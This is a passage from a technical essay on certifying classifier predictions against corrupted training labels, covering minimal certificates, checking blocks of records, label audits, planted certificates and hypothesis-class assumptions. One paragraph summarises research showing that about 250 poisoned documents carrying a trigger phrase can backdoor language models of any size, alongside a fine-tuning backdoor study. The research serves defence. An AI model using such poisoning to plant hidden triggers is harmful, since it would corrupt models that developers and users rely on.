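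A single pass is enough. If the bank put a record back, the list at that point could not force the label without it, and removing more records can't change that. The final list is therefore a minimal certificate. The bank never has to recheck that some classifier stays within the budget, since removing records cannot add mistakes.

The certificate this procedure finds is already within the worst-case limit on length. The proof that a certificate of at most s_b − 1 records exists began with the smallest certificate but used only the fact that no record could be removed, so every minimal certificate is within the limit. Deletion is therefore a constructive procedure for extracting the shorter certificate, although Blum and colleagues remark that there might be none. The obstacle is the computation each test requires. With an ERM oracle, the bank needs one call per record, or 10,000 in all.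 Without one, each test for linear classifiers may run into the hardness described above.

The list that remains depends on the order in which the bank tries to delete records. Suppose b = 1 and the training set consists of 11 borrowers who repaid. Five form a regular pentagon around the applicant, and six form two separate triangles around her. If the bank tries to remove the triangles first, it finishes with the five records of the pentagon, but if it starts with the pentagon, it finishes with the six records of the triangles and can't drop any of them. The difference can be much larger in 12 dimensions, where deletion can end with the 49-record arrangement for b = 1 even if the data include two correctly labelled copies of x, which would have been enough. The bank can repeat the procedure in different orders and keep the shortest result, but it will not know whether a shorter list exists.

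With plenty of data, the bank can avoid the hard tests by collecting blocks. A block is a set of records that would force the applicant's label if the records' own labels were all correct. Suppose all the bank's records are points in the plane with the label +1. The bank can use a linear program to look for weights that make the applicant's point a weighted average of the records. A standard solver returns a solution that uses at most three records, and these form a block. The bank sets them aside and runs the program again on the remaining records, until it has b + 1 blocks.

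This can fail, because an early block may use up records that later ones need. But each block removes at most three records, so it lowers the minimum number of mistakes a classifier must make on the remaining data by at most three. If every half-plane that gives the applicant −1 makes more than 3b mistakes, the bank is certain to find all b + 1 blocks. For b = 50 this means more than 150 mistakes, and the whole search takes 51 linear programs. In d dimensions the requirement is more than (d + 1)b mistakes. The chunks in Blum and colleagues' proof for large samples serve the same purpose, since testing a chunk with b = 0 is also a linear program.

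### Checking a list that someone else supplies

The applicant does not need to know how the bank found its list. She can confirm that some classifier stays within the budget by asking the bank for one and counting its mistakes. It is more laborious to confirm that every classifier giving her the other label exceeds the budget.

For half-planes, she can try every choice of b wrong records. Each time, she leaves those records out and uses a linear program to test whether any half-plane fits the rest and gives her the other label. If none of the programs finds one, the list forces her label. With b = 3 and a list of 12 records, she has to solve 220 linear programs. If the bank had given her all 10,000 records, she would have to solve about 1.7 × 10¹¹, which would take more than five years at a thousandth of a second each.

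If the 12 records form four separate triangles, and the bank marks which triangle each record belongs to, she needs only four programs. Each confirms that one triangle is a block, and four separate blocks are enough for b = 3.

| What the applicant receives | b | Records | Linear programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pentagon around her | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Two triangles | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Twelve records in no particular order | 3 | 12 | 220 |
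| Four triangles | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| The full training set | 3 | 10,000 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ |
| 153 records in no particular order | 50 | 153 | 7 × 10⁴⁰ |
| 51 triangles | 50 | 153 | 51 |

Trying every choice takes this much computation, but there are faster methods in the plane. If all the records have the label +1, the applicant can compute the Tukey depth of her own point by rotating a line around it and counting the borrowers on each side. A computer can do this easily even with 10,000 records. This shortcut isn't available when there are many facts per borrower, and the arrangement into blocks then matters much more.

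For blocks, the bank can also supply the weights, so the applicant doesn't have to solve the linear programs. In the earlier example, she had an income of 40 and a debt of 20, and three borrowers who repaid were at (20, 10), (60, 10) and (40, 40). The average of these three points is (40, 20), which is her own position. A half-plane that gives all three the label +1 also gives their average +1, so she can check this block with a pocket calculator. The other triangle in that example, with corners at (22, 11), (58, 11) and (40, 38), has the same average. Together the two triangles prove her label for b = 1.

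Anyone can show that a certificate is false by presenting a classifier that gives the applicant the other label and makes at most b mistakes on the list, since those mistakes are easy to count. A valid certificate without blocks may have no equally simple proof. The hardness result covers lists from a bank as well as full training sets, because it doesn't depend on where the records came from. If every valid certificate for linear classifiers had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, the problem classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt.

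The shortest list is therefore not always the best one to give the applicant. The pentagon has one record fewer than the two triangles but takes five programs to check instead of two. With larger budgets and more facts per borrower, deleting a few more records could break up the blocks and leave her with a list she has no practical way to verify. A bank that wants her to be able to check its claim should stop deleting once it has b + 1 separate blocks.

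## The assumption that at most b labels are wrong

If the bank supplies separate blocks, the applicant can confirm by calculation that they force her label. But the calculation uses the labels as the bank recorded them, and the proof works only if at most b of those labels are wrong. Clerical errors or a deliberate attack could push the number above b. However, the limit has to hold only for the records on her list, and a person can investigate a short list.

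### Checking the labels by hand

Suppose the bank knows ten facts about each borrower, and H contains the linear classifiers in ten dimensions. A block then needs at most 11 records. For a budget of 5, the bank gives her six separate blocks, or at most 66 records in all. Nobody has to investigate these records if she accepts that at most five of their labels are wrong.

Alternatively, somebody can confirm all 11 labels in one block. The true rule then makes no mistakes on that block, so if it is in H, it gives the applicant the label that the block forces. This proof doesn't need a limit on the number of wrong labels. The applicant's label would be right even if an attacker had corrupted every other record the bank holds.

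The difference grows with the budget. With b = 50, the bank needs 51 unchecked blocks, or 561 records, but one confirmed block of 11 records is still enough. For thresholds, one confirmed borrower who failed to repay and whose score is at least as high as the applicant's can replace 51 unchecked ones.

A checker who finds a wrong label can abandon that block and start on the next. If one label in ten is wrong and the errors fall at random, a block of 11 has a 31% chance of containing no errors, and she needs about 22 checks on average to get through an error-free block. If one label in a hundred is wrong, she needs about 12.

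Checking only part of a block can also help. In the hospital example, normal readings at 3.8, 4.0, 4.5 and 4.7 certified that a reading of 4.2 is normal when b = 1. If the hospital confirms that the reading at 4.0 is normal, the true interval cannot lie entirely above 4.2. The certificate then no longer needs the record at 3.8. The unchecked readings at 4.5 and 4.7 are still enough on the other side, because at most one of their labels is wrong.

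Checking a whole dataset takes much more work. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports on an audit of 400,000 scanned documents that researchers use to test document classifiers. Seven students took about two years to go through all the labels. *ICONIC-444* (2026) describes a collection of 3.1 million images, about 2% of which were inspected by hand, and calls checking the rest impractical.

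Checkers also make mistakes. *Hard or Mislabeled?* by Guo (2026) tested one person on image labels whose correctness was already known. That person never rejected a correct label but missed four of the 14 wrong ones. Suppose 11% of labels are wrong and a checker misses errors at that rate. A block of 11 labels that passes the check still has a 32% chance of containing a wrong label, compared with 72% for an unchecked block. If three separate blocks pass, the chance that all three contain a wrong label is about 3%, provided the errors are independent. So it can be worth allowing for a few wrong labels even after a check.

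Loan outcomes are probably easier to verify than picture labels, because the bank has account histories. Other labels are partly a matter of opinion. Two teams have independently relabelled the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. According to Guo, the teams agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images.

### Contesting a decision

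A rejected applicant who receives six blocks knows that she has to dispute at least one label in each. If the true rule is linear and she would repay, every block contains a wrong label. If she confirms that all the labels in any one block are correct, and the true rule is linear, then she would not repay.

To defeat the certificate, she has to find a wrong label in every block. If she finds only one, five blocks remain, and the budget of 5 allows at most four wrong labels among them, so at least one block has no errors. Finding an error in every block would only remove the proof that she will not repay. To prove that she will, the corrected records would have to certify the other label.

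Gupta and colleagues suggest that people in her position use another list, the records that a classifier gets wrong when it gives her the label she wants. Their method for bounding the number of mistakes can also return this list. She would look for incorrect labels in it and use any she finds to contest the decision. If that classifier is the true rule, all of the listed labels are wrong, so confirming that one of them is correct rules the classifier out. Other classifiers may still give her the label she wants, each with its own list of mistakes. Confirming a block rules out all such classifiers at once.

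Both lists consist of other people's loans, so an applicant could rarely check either one alone. An ombudsman or a court-appointed expert might check it for her, and 11 account histories are a manageable request.

### What each kind of corruption can do

Attackers can change a training set in several ways, but b limits only the number of wrong labels. The table shows what a single change can do.

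| Change to one record | Adds a wrong label? | Can take a certificate away? |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a correct label | Yes | Yes |
| Add a record with a false label | Yes | No, if the total stays within b |
| Add a record with a correct label | No | No |
| Delete a correctly labelled record | No | Yes |
| Alter the facts so that the label becomes wrong | Yes | Yes |
| Alter the facts but leave the label right | No | Yes |

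The bound b does not limit changes to the training data that add no wrong labels. Such changes cannot make a certificate false, but they can leave an applicant without one. For example, an attacker could delete every borrower whose score lies between the true cut-off and the applicant's, and these deletions would not count towards b.

False insertions damage certificates less than label flips do. For thresholds, b + 1 useful records are enough if the attacker can only add records, compared with 2b + 1 if the attacker can flip labels.

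Alterations to the facts are harder to classify. Suppose the true cut-off is 50, and a borrower with a score of 47 failed to repay. If an attacker changes the score to 42, the label −1 is still right, and the record is harmless. If the attacker changes it to 57, the label is wrong for the score on file, even though the borrower did fail to repay. Checking only the outcome of the loan would miss this error, so a check has to cover the facts as well.

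Whether a label is right also depends on how points are represented in H. In the experiment by Shafahi and colleagues, the label "dog" on the poisoned picture was correct for a classifier of pictures. But the layer they retrained takes an internal representation as input, and the poisoned picture's representation nearly coincided with that of a fish picture. If the two representations had been identical, no classifier using them as input could have labelled both pictures correctly.

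Balcan and colleagues let an attacker replace both the facts and the label of a record, and they count every replaced record towards the limit, even if its new label is right. A certificate's assumption that at most b labels are wrong is easier to satisfy, because replaced records with correct labels do not count towards b.

### Planted certificates

An attacker who can produce more than b wrong labels can make the bank certify a false prediction. Suppose b = 2 and the true cut-off is 50, so an applicant with a score of 53 will repay. The bank has records labelled −1 at scores of 20, 30 and 40, and +1 at 55, 58, 60, 70 and 80. The attacker flips the labels at 55, 58 and 60 to −1.

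These three records now form a certificate that she will not repay. Every cut-off that predicts +1 for her disagrees with all three labels, which exceeds the budget, while a cut-off at 65 agrees with all three. They therefore meet both conditions of the definition, but the conclusion is false.

The bank can test its premises by checking that some classifier in H disagrees with at most b labels in the full data, but this check can miss a planted certificate. In this example, the cut-off at 65 fits all eight records, so the check shows no sign of the attack.

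The result changes if the bank also has borrowers at 51, 52 and 53 who repaid, and the attacker doesn't change their labels. A cut-off at 50 disagrees with the labels of the three flipped records, and one at 65 disagrees with those of the three new ones. Every cut-off disagrees with at least three labels, so the bank learns that one of its premises is false.

The test exposes a planted certificate whenever the remaining correctly labelled records would certify the right label by themselves. To avoid detection, the attacker has to suppress that evidence too. If b = 50 and 200 honest borrowers have scores between the true cut-off and the applicant's, the attacker has to plant 51 false labels and also mislabel or remove at least 150 of those borrowers. Applicants close to the cut-off have less protection, because the attacker may have few honest records to suppress.

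The applicant cannot run this test. She sees −1 at 55, 58 and 60, but an honest bank would show her the same labels if the true cut-off were 65. She has to trust that some classifier fits the full training set within the budget, which Blum and colleagues assume.

A checker can still verify labels. If the true rule is in H, a false certificate made of separate blocks has at least one wrong label in every block. With 66 records in six blocks of 11, carefully checking any one block is therefore certain to find an error. If each block contained exactly one error, 11 records picked at random from all 66 would miss every error 32% of the time. A checker who can check only a few labels should therefore check those in a single block.

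### The objection that nobody knows b

The bank does not know how many of its labels are wrong, so a guarantee based on the assumption that at most 50 are wrong may seem to rest on a guess.

One answer is to report the largest budget under which each prediction holds, as Balcan and colleagues do, instead of fixing one budget in advance. The bank might tell one applicant that her label holds as long as at most 60 records are wrong, and another that his holds as long as at most three are.

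The number ranks predictions by how much corruption they can withstand, so the bank could send the fragile ones to a loan officer, but it does not measure how much corruption there is. The applicant has to judge whether 60 wrong labels are plausible, and she probably knows less about the bank's clerks than the bank does. Her list of six blocks also supports a budget of only 5 wrong labels, even if the full data would support 60.

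The bank can state this level as a count or as a share of the data. A share suits clerical errors, which tend to become more numerous as the number of records grows, while a count suits an attacker with limited access, such as an employee who can edit only a few dozen accounts. A bank worried about both could multiply an estimated error rate by the number of records, then add the number of records an insider could change.

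### How many labels are wrong in practice

Error rates in public datasets vary widely. An inspection of 63,936 images in *ICONIC-444* found 25 with unexpected content, which suggests an error rate below 0.05%. Guo counts 0.8% of the test labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, as wrong because most people chose another category. The rate for ImageNet's validation images is 11.1% or 15.7%, depending on which of two relabellings is the reference.

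Larson and Leach found that about 10.5% of RVL-CDIP's labels were wrong. Roughly half of these were on documents that fit none of the 16 categories, so no label would have been right. Another 1.5% of the collection fit more than one category. A bank has similar cases, such as a restructured loan that the borrower is still paying off.

At a 10% error rate, a bank with 10,000 records would have 1,000 wrong labels. Allowing for 1,000 wrong labels in ten dimensions takes 1,001 separate blocks, or 11,011 records, which is more than the bank has. Even the arrangement that uses the fewest records would usually need at least 2,011. If labels are this unreliable, a certificate that covers every error in the training set is impractical for most purposes.

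A short list may still be sound, because it contains only a few of the errors. The table is for six blocks of 11 records, under the assumption that wrong labels occur at random and independently.

| Share of labels that are wrong | Average number wrong among 66 | Chance that at most five are wrong | Chance that at least one block is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.5 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
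| 10.5% | 6.9 | 30% | 88% |
| 11.1% | 7.3 | 25% | 85% |
| 15.7% | 10.4 | 4% | 63% |

The last column is higher than the one before it because several errors can fall in the same block. If at most five labels are wrong, the predicted label is right, but it can also be right when more than five are wrong. With one wrong label in ten, though, even 88% is much weaker than a proof.

The table's figures are also optimistic because real errors cluster. In RVL-CDIP, the share of erroneous labels ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31% for letters. Of the documents labeled as letters that the auditors assigned to a new category, 84% were memos. Errors of this kind gather at the boundary between two categories, where correct labels matter most for classification.

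Selecting records can concentrate errors further. Guo ran 66 image classifiers on ImageNet's validation set and selected the images that all of them got wrong. Among these, 61% of the labels were wrong, compared with 11.1% overall. Searching for certificates can have the same effect. If an applicant would repay, every −1 record at or above her score has a wrong label, so a threshold certificate against her consists entirely of errors, even if errors are rare in the full data.

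A bank can estimate its error rate from a sample, but the estimate may be too low. An earlier estimate for RVL-CDIP, which Larson worked on, used 1,000 training documents from each category. The full review found a rate 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points higher, depending on whether documents that fit several categories count as errors. Chance would not explain a difference that large. Larson and Leach suspect that people notice some errors only after seeing a whole category.

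Software that searches for wrong labels has trouble with systematic errors, because a model trained on the labels learns the errors too. It can also miss deliberate ones. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) examines an attack on 50,000 images that changes 3% of the labels and nothing else. Automated audits worked much better when they compared images using a network that had never been trained on those labels. But an attacker who knew which audit to expect could choose flips that the otherwise best audit almost entirely missed. Such tools can reduce the number of wrong labels, but they do not give a reliable upper limit on how many remain.

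### How few changes are enough

The other question is how many wrong labels a prediction can withstand. Gupta and colleagues show a handwritten 0 that a linear classifier can label as a 4 if two of the 1,404 training labels change. A certificate for the label 0 can therefore have a budget of at most 1.

Their paper's introduction gives an average robustness as low as 3% of the training set. This is an average of upper bounds, so the true figures may be lower. Even by these upper bounds, two of the 15 datasets fall below 3%. The table gives some of the results as shares of the training data.

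| Dataset | Training records | Average upper bound on label changes | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,404 | 11 | 0.8% |
| Letters | 1,335 | 38 | 2.9% |
| Essays (BERT) | 11,678 | 351 | 3.0% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 2,542 | 3.2% |
| Pictures of clothing | 10,800 | 1,390 | 12.9% |
| Loans | 11,200 | 3,548 | 31.7% |

An error rate like RVL-CDIP's would be several times the average bound in the first four datasets. At that rate, most predictions in those datasets could not have a certificate that covers every wrong label, whatever search method the owner used. The high figure for loans may partly reflect noisy records rather than strong evidence.

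When more than b labels are wrong, the guarantee no longer holds, but the prediction may not change. Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels that their method had identified and then trained new classifiers. On average, these gave the test point the attacker's label 93% of the time for the loans, 33% for the census data and 17% for the digits. The attack can fail because ordinary training often finds a different classifier that also fits the altered data reasonably well. In the census data, flipping two or four times as many labels sharply reduced accuracy without making the attack succeed more often, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has reason to flip few labels.

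In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of changes an attacker needs to make grows with the amount of training data. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added documents that contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, so that a model would produce gibberish after the phrase but otherwise write normally. The attack worked at every model size with 250 such documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

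Different attacks need different numbers of corrupted examples. In the fine-tuning experiments of *SilentCall* (2026), the number of corrupted examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the attack needed roughly 750 to 1,000 of them.

These results concern backdoors in language models, not flipped labels, so 250 is not an estimate of b. They do show that corrupted data can do harm even when it is a small share of the total. They also differ from the theory of certificates, in which additional honest records eventually outweigh any fixed number of wrong labels for an applicant with a positive certificate coefficient. This is possibly because clean text does not contain the trigger phrase, so adding more of it provides no evidence about how the model should respond to the phrase. Similarly, an applicant whose score falls in a range where the bank has no borrowers has a coefficient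 of zero.

An attacker can also corrupt a large number of examples. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an outsider could poison 0.01% of a public set of 400 million images for about $60. To cover such an attack, b would have to be at least 40,000. For data collected from the open web, confirming one short block is probably more practical than justifying a value of b.

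## The assumption that the true rule belongs to the chosen class

Confirming every label in a block makes the budget b unnecessary, but the proof still assumes that the true rule h* belongs to the hypothesis class H. Checking labels does not test this assumption. If H is too narrow to contain h*, a list of correct records can certify a wrong label.

### A valid certificate for a wrong label

The hospital in the earlier example classifies a blood reading as normal (+1) between two limits and abnormal (−1) outside them. Suppose the true limits are 3.5 and 5.0, but the hospital believes that only low readings are a problem, so its H contains thresholds, which label every reading at or above a cut-off as normal. A patient has a reading of 5.6, and the hospital has normal readings on file at 4.5 and 4.7.

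With b = 1, these two records certify that 5.6 is normal. Any cut-off that labels 5.6 abnormal must be above it and so gets both records wrong, while a cut-off at 4 gets both right. The list meets both conditions of the definition and contains no errors, yet the patient's reading is abnormal. Her doctor could repeat both older blood tests and find no mistake. More normal readings would only make the certificate look stronger. With 61 normal readings below 5.6, the hospital could claim that the label holds even if 60 records are wrong.

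The hospital may be able to detect the problem from its full data. If it also has abnormal readings at 5.2 and 5.4, every threshold makes at least two mistakes on the four records, so one of the premises must be false. But if it has only the abnormal reading at 5.2, a cut-off at 4 makes a single mistake, which the budget allows, and the hospital would treat its only evidence of an upper limit as a clerical error.

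The company with 500 laptops could make a worse mistake, because its class, which comes from Blum and colleagues, assumes that exactly one laptop is infected. If none are infected, 499 correct clean scans certify that the last laptop is infected, although nobody has seen an infected one. A clean scan of the last laptop would reveal the error, because no classifier in H fits 500 clean scans.

The proof still works when h* is outside H, as long as some classifier in H gives x the correct label and makes at most b mistakes on the list. For a patient with a reading of 4.8, the threshold at 3.5 is such a classifier, so the hospital gets the right label from the two records at 4.5 and 4.7 even though its class is wrong. But the hospital cannot tell from these records that the certificate is sound for 4.8 and unsound for 5.6.

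The hospital can test the class against later diagnoses. One confirmed diagnosis that contradicts a certificate proves that one of the certificate's premises is false. If 300 randomly chosen certified patients all have the certified label, the hospital can be 95% confident that at most 1% of certified labels in that population are wrong. This bound on the average error rate is weaker than the guarantee for each patient that the proof was meant to give.

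Such tests can also miss errors, as Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) found for a related problem in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. They studied image classifiers and listed candidate accounts of how each network identifies a digit, such as by its shape or ink colour. Their method edits an image, observes the network's response and discards the candidates that predicted a different response. It stops when no permitted edit could distinguish between the remaining candidates. If the true account is among the original candidates, all those that remain correctly predict the network's response to every permitted edit.

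Some networks bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on. Khanzadeh and colleagues say that certificates covering changes to that unit could then be "silently void". Twenty further random tests refuted 69% of these certificates.

### The cost of a wider class

The hospital could avoid its mistake by using intervals instead of thresholds. The certificate for 5.6 would disappear, because an interval could contain 4.5 and 4.7 and end before 5.6. But widening H also removes certificates for correct labels, because the wider class keeps every classifier from the narrow one and adds others that may disagree about x.

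If H contains every possible function, only repeated copies of x can certify x's label. Large neural networks come close to this extreme. For example, the layer that Shafahi and colleagues retrained in their poisoning experiment had more weights than training pictures. Such a layer can usually fit all the training pictures and still give a new picture either label, so they can't certify the new picture's label even with b = 0.

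A small example shows the stages in between. The bank has eight records, with the label −1 at scores of 20, 30 and 40 and the label +1 at 48, 50, 56, 60 and 70. Its chosen class contains all rules that switch between +1 and −1 at most a given number of times along the scale. The table lists the scores at which the eight records certify a prediction when b = 1.

| Most switches allowed | Scores certified as −1 | Scores certified as +1 |
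|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, since no rule stays within the budget | None |
| 1 | 30 and below | 50 and above |
| 2 | 30 only | 50 to 60 |
| 3 or more | None | None |

With a one-switch class, the bank can certify predictions for most of the scale, but it must assume that as the score rises, repayment either never becomes less likely or never becomes more likely. Two switches allow for borrowers with very high scores who fail to repay, but the bank loses its certificates above 60. With three switches, a rule can reverse the prediction in a small interval around any score while disagreeing with at most one record, so no certificates remain. Allowing more switches makes the bank's assumption more plausible but reduces the number of applicants it can certify.

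The bank also has to choose the class H before it looks at the applicant. Otherwise, it could choose an H that contains only a classifier that rejects everybody, and certify the applicant's rejection with an empty list.

### Reporting how simple the rule must be

Blum and Saless do not fix the class in advance. They start from a very flexible one and use a complexity measure, which assigns a number to each classifier. For a test point x and a budget b, their learner outputs a label y and two complexity levels:

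- c_low is the lowest complexity of any classifier that makes at most b mistakes on the training set and gives x the label y.
- c_high is the lowest complexity of any classifier that makes at most b mistakes and gives x a different label.

If at most b records are corrupt and the true rule has complexity below c_high, then y is correct. A true rule that gave x a different label would be one of the classifiers that define c_high, so its complexity would be at least c_high. The learner abstains when c_high is no greater than c_low.

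For any complexity limit c with c_low ≤ c < c_high, the full training set is an ordinary certificate for the class of rules with complexity at most c. The learner thus reports which classes would support the prediction, much as a robustly reliable learner reports which budgets would support it. The applicant can then judge whether the true rule is likely to be simple enough to belong to one of these classes.

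The following results are for an applicant with a score of 53. They use the bank's eight records, and the number of switches as the measure.

| Budget b | Label | c_low | c_high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | +1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | None | 1 | 1 |
| 3 or 4 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 or more | None | 0 | 0 |

With b = 1, she will repay if the true rule has at most two switches. With b = 3, the guarantee covers only rules that never switch, so the bank would have to assume that everyone repays or that nobody does. In the hospital's example, the normal readings at 4.5 and 4.7 give the label "normal" for 5.6 with c_high = 1. This would show the doctor that a single switch could make the reading abnormal, which the original certificate did not show.

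The general algorithm searches for the simplest classifier within the budget, notes its label for x, and then searches for the simplest one that gives x a different label. For switches, Blum and Saless use dynamic programming to fill the stored tables described earlier, so they don't have to repeat the second search for every applicant.

The learner fills its tables by going through the records from left to right, with separate entries for classifiers that end on +1 and those that end on −1. At a record labelled +1, a classifier that ends on +1 either had that label already or adds one switch, while a classifier that ends on −1 misclassifies the record, which counts as a mistake. A second pass fills the same tables from right to left.

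For the score of 53 with b = 0, the left side switches once and ends on +1, and the right side starts on +1 and never switches. Labeling 53 as −1 adds two switches, for a total of three. With b = 2, a classifier can ignore the records at 48 and 50. The left side then stays at −1, and one switch after 53 is enough.

Blum and Saless also prove that if the true rule has c switches, a clean random sample of order (b + 1)c/ε, up to logarithmic factors, is enough for such a guarantee to cover all but a share ε of the population. They mark off an interval on each side of every switch, each containing a share ε/2c of the population. Once each interval has b + 1 records, any classifier within the budget must label at least one record in each interval correctly. It therefore has to switch close to where the true rule does, and if it is limited to c switches, it cannot switch anywhere else.

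For two switches and b = 5, their formula gives about 2,400 records to cover 90% of applicants with 99% probability. This figure applies if the attacker can only add records. If the attacker can flip labels, each interval needs 2b + 1 records, which raises the total to about 2,800.

### Distance as a measure of complexity

Switches make sense only when each borrower has a single score. For borrowers described by more facts, Blum and Saless suggest using the distance from x to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently, which they call the local margin. They define the complexity as 1 divided by this distance. With this definition, H can contain every function.

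With a budget of b, a classifier that gives x the label −1 must label at least one of the b + 1 nearest +1 records correctly, so its margin is at most the distance to the farthest of them. Suppose b = 2, the third-nearest borrower who repaid is at distance 4 from the applicant, and the third-nearest who did not repay is at distance 9. The learner predicts repayment with c_low = 1/9 and c_high = 1/4. The label is correct if at most two records are wrong and the true label does not change within distance 4 of the applicant.

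The three nearest borrowers who repaid then form a certificate of the shortest possible length, b + 1. But whether the assumption holds depends on how the bank measures distance. Recording income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars would change which borrowers are nearest to her.

Another measure, the global margin, requires the boundary to stay at least a distance r from every correctly labelled record as well as from x. Two records with different labels that are less than 2r apart cannot both be correctly labelled, so the learner must discard at least one record from each such pair. Finding the fewest records to discard is the vertex cover problem that made linear classifiers hard. With two labels, however, every conflict is between a +1 record and a −1 record, so a fast matching algorithm can solve the problem. Blum and Saless prove that it is NP-hard with three or more labels.

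### When no classifier in the class is perfect

Credit scores do not determine who repays, so even the best cut-off will be wrong about some borrowers. Balcan and colleagues extend their learner to this situation, which learning theorists call the agnostic setting. They choose a tolerance ν and treat a classifier as good if its error on the uncorrupted training data is at most ν.

When the learner outputs a label y with level η, it guarantees that every good classifier in H gives x the label y, as long as the attacker has corrupted at most a fraction η of the data. It does not guarantee that y is correct. If H contains a good classifier and the attack stays within that limit, the prediction can be wrong only where all the good classifiers are wrong. If two good classifiers disagree about x, the learner has to abstain.

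To compute this, the learner allows an error of η + ν on the data it receives, since the attack can add at most η to a good classifier's error. Suppose the bank has 10,000 records, the best cut-off is wrong on 8% of them, and b is 50. The bank can then make the guarantee for an applicant if all cut-offs with at most 850 mistakes agree on her.

Balcan and colleagues also show that an applicant keeps the guarantee under every attack exactly when all classifiers with an error of at most 2η + ν on the honest data agree on that applicant. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and 92% of borrowers at or above 50 repay, while 8% of those below do. Moving the cut-off by one point adds 0.84 percentage points of error. With η = 0.5%, the bank can protect everyone whose score is outside the range from about 48.8 to 51.2. If repayment followed the cut-off perfectly, the exposed range would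 be 49 to 51, so the noise removes few guarantees.

When this assumption fails, a certificate guarantees only the label that the best rule in the class would give, whatever the attacker did. For example, an applicant with a score of 60 has a guaranteed label of +1 because the best cut-off would accept her, but she still has an 8% chance of not repaying.

The guarantee also has no short certificate. The list that the bank selects could include all 800 honest exceptions and the 50 corrupted records, so it needs at least 851 records to withstand 850 mistakes. The bank also has to know ν. If it sets ν too low, there may be no good classifiers, and if it sets ν too high, fewer applicants receive a guarantee.

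Noise makes targeted attacks much more damaging to average accuracy. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* shows that the lowest achievable excess error over the best classifier is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension. In the realizable case, it is of order dη. With d = 1 and η = 0.5%, and ignoring constants, the excess error is about 7% instead of 0.5%.

The proof builds on a problem with a single point. Suppose 10,000 applicants have identical records and 5,020 of them repaid. A learner predicts whatever the majority did. If the next applicant will repay, an attacker flips 21 labels from "repaid" to "not repaid", which changes the majority. If she will not repay, the attacker leaves the data alone. The learner is wrong in both cases, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

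A learner can limit the damage by choosing its classifier at random, giving each one a probability that falls exponentially with the number of mistakes it makes. A few flipped labels then change the probabilities only slightly. This improves average performance but gives an individual applicant no guarantee. Balcan and colleagues' learner would abstain on all these applicants.

### Classes built on learned features

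The number of switches and the distance between raw pixels are implausible measures of simplicity for photographs. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) instead builds the class on the output of a trained neural network. The network's encoder turns each picture into a vector of numbers called features. The network's head then uses these features to compute one score per category and picks the category with the highest score. The class consists of heads that all use the same fixed encoder.

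The margin of a category is its score minus the highest score of any other category. Khosravani requires each margin to be Lipschitz, which means that it changes by at most a constant L times the distance between two vectors. Every labelled picture i also has a minimum margin mᵢ for its own label, taken from a head trained on the labelled pictures. For a new picture at a distance d from picture i, two bounds follow:

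- The margin of picture i's category is at least mᵢ − Ld, because it starts at mᵢ or more and can fall by at most Ld.
- The margin of every other category is at most −mᵢ + Ld. At picture i, the other categories trail by at least mᵢ, and they can gain at most Ld.

The method keeps the strongest bounds for each category and rules out any category whose upper bound is negative. It forces a label if only one category remains, or if one category's lower bound is above the upper bounds of all the others. Otherwise it abstains. Two optional parameters make these tests stricter.

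Suppose L = 2, and a picture labelled "dog" has a minimum margin of 3. For a new picture at a distance of 1 from it, the margin for "dog" is at least 1 and every other margin is at most −1, so the label must be "dog". At a distance of 2, the bounds are −1 and 1, which don't determine the label. In general, any new picture closer than mᵢ/L to a labelled picture must have the same label. Here that distance is 1.5. If L is the same for all categories and the optional parameters are zero, the method reduces to this one rule, and the certificate is a single labelled picture.

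Khosravani tested the method on the test images of CIFAR-10 (10,000 pictures of objects and animals) and SVHN (26,032 pictures of house-number digits). Both datasets have ten categories. A ResNet-18 network trained on the separate training images supplied 512 features per picture. The method could then obtain labels for 0.5% to 5% of the test pictures, or 50 to 500 labels on CIFAR-10.

Khosravani compared three ways of choosing which pictures to label. Greedy coverage picks the picture with the most uncovered neighbours within a fixed radius, k-centre picks the one farthest from those already chosen, and the third picks at random. The table gives the largest share of pictures that received a forced label.

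| Pictures and selection method | 0.5% labelled | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, greedy coverage | 80.4% | 82.5% | 80.8% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10, random | 51.5% | 69.2% | 74.9% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10, k-centre | 13.9% | 21.3% | 29.7% | 42.1% |
| SVHN, greedy coverage | 77.9% | 72.1% | 68.2% | 60.8% |
| SVHN, random | 68.2% | 62.6% | 77.9% | 84.4% |
| SVHN, k-centre | 33.6% | 39.7% | 56.8% | 58.0% |

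Fifty labels were enough to force a label on four-fifths of the CIFAR-10 pictures, probably because the encoder had already learned to separate the categories. But on SVHN, the greedy method's coverage fell from 77.9% to 60.8% as the number of labels rose tenfold. Each new set of labels produces a different trained head, with different margins and a different L. If the class H had been fixed, adding records could never have weakened a certificate in this way.

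Khosravani's main text shows the error rates only as curves, without numbers. It describes the error on forced labels as low in several settings and competitive with that of standard methods that abstain when the network's confidence is low. Those methods can give answers for more pictures.

The method certifies only that all heads in the class agree, so even a very low error would not make the certificate a proof of correctness. Khosravani says that agreement implies correctness only under further assumptions, such as well-separated categories. The true labels would have to come from a head that satisfies the Lipschitz limit and has the required margin at every labelled picture. Those margins come from the trained head, so there is no particular reason for the true rule to share them.

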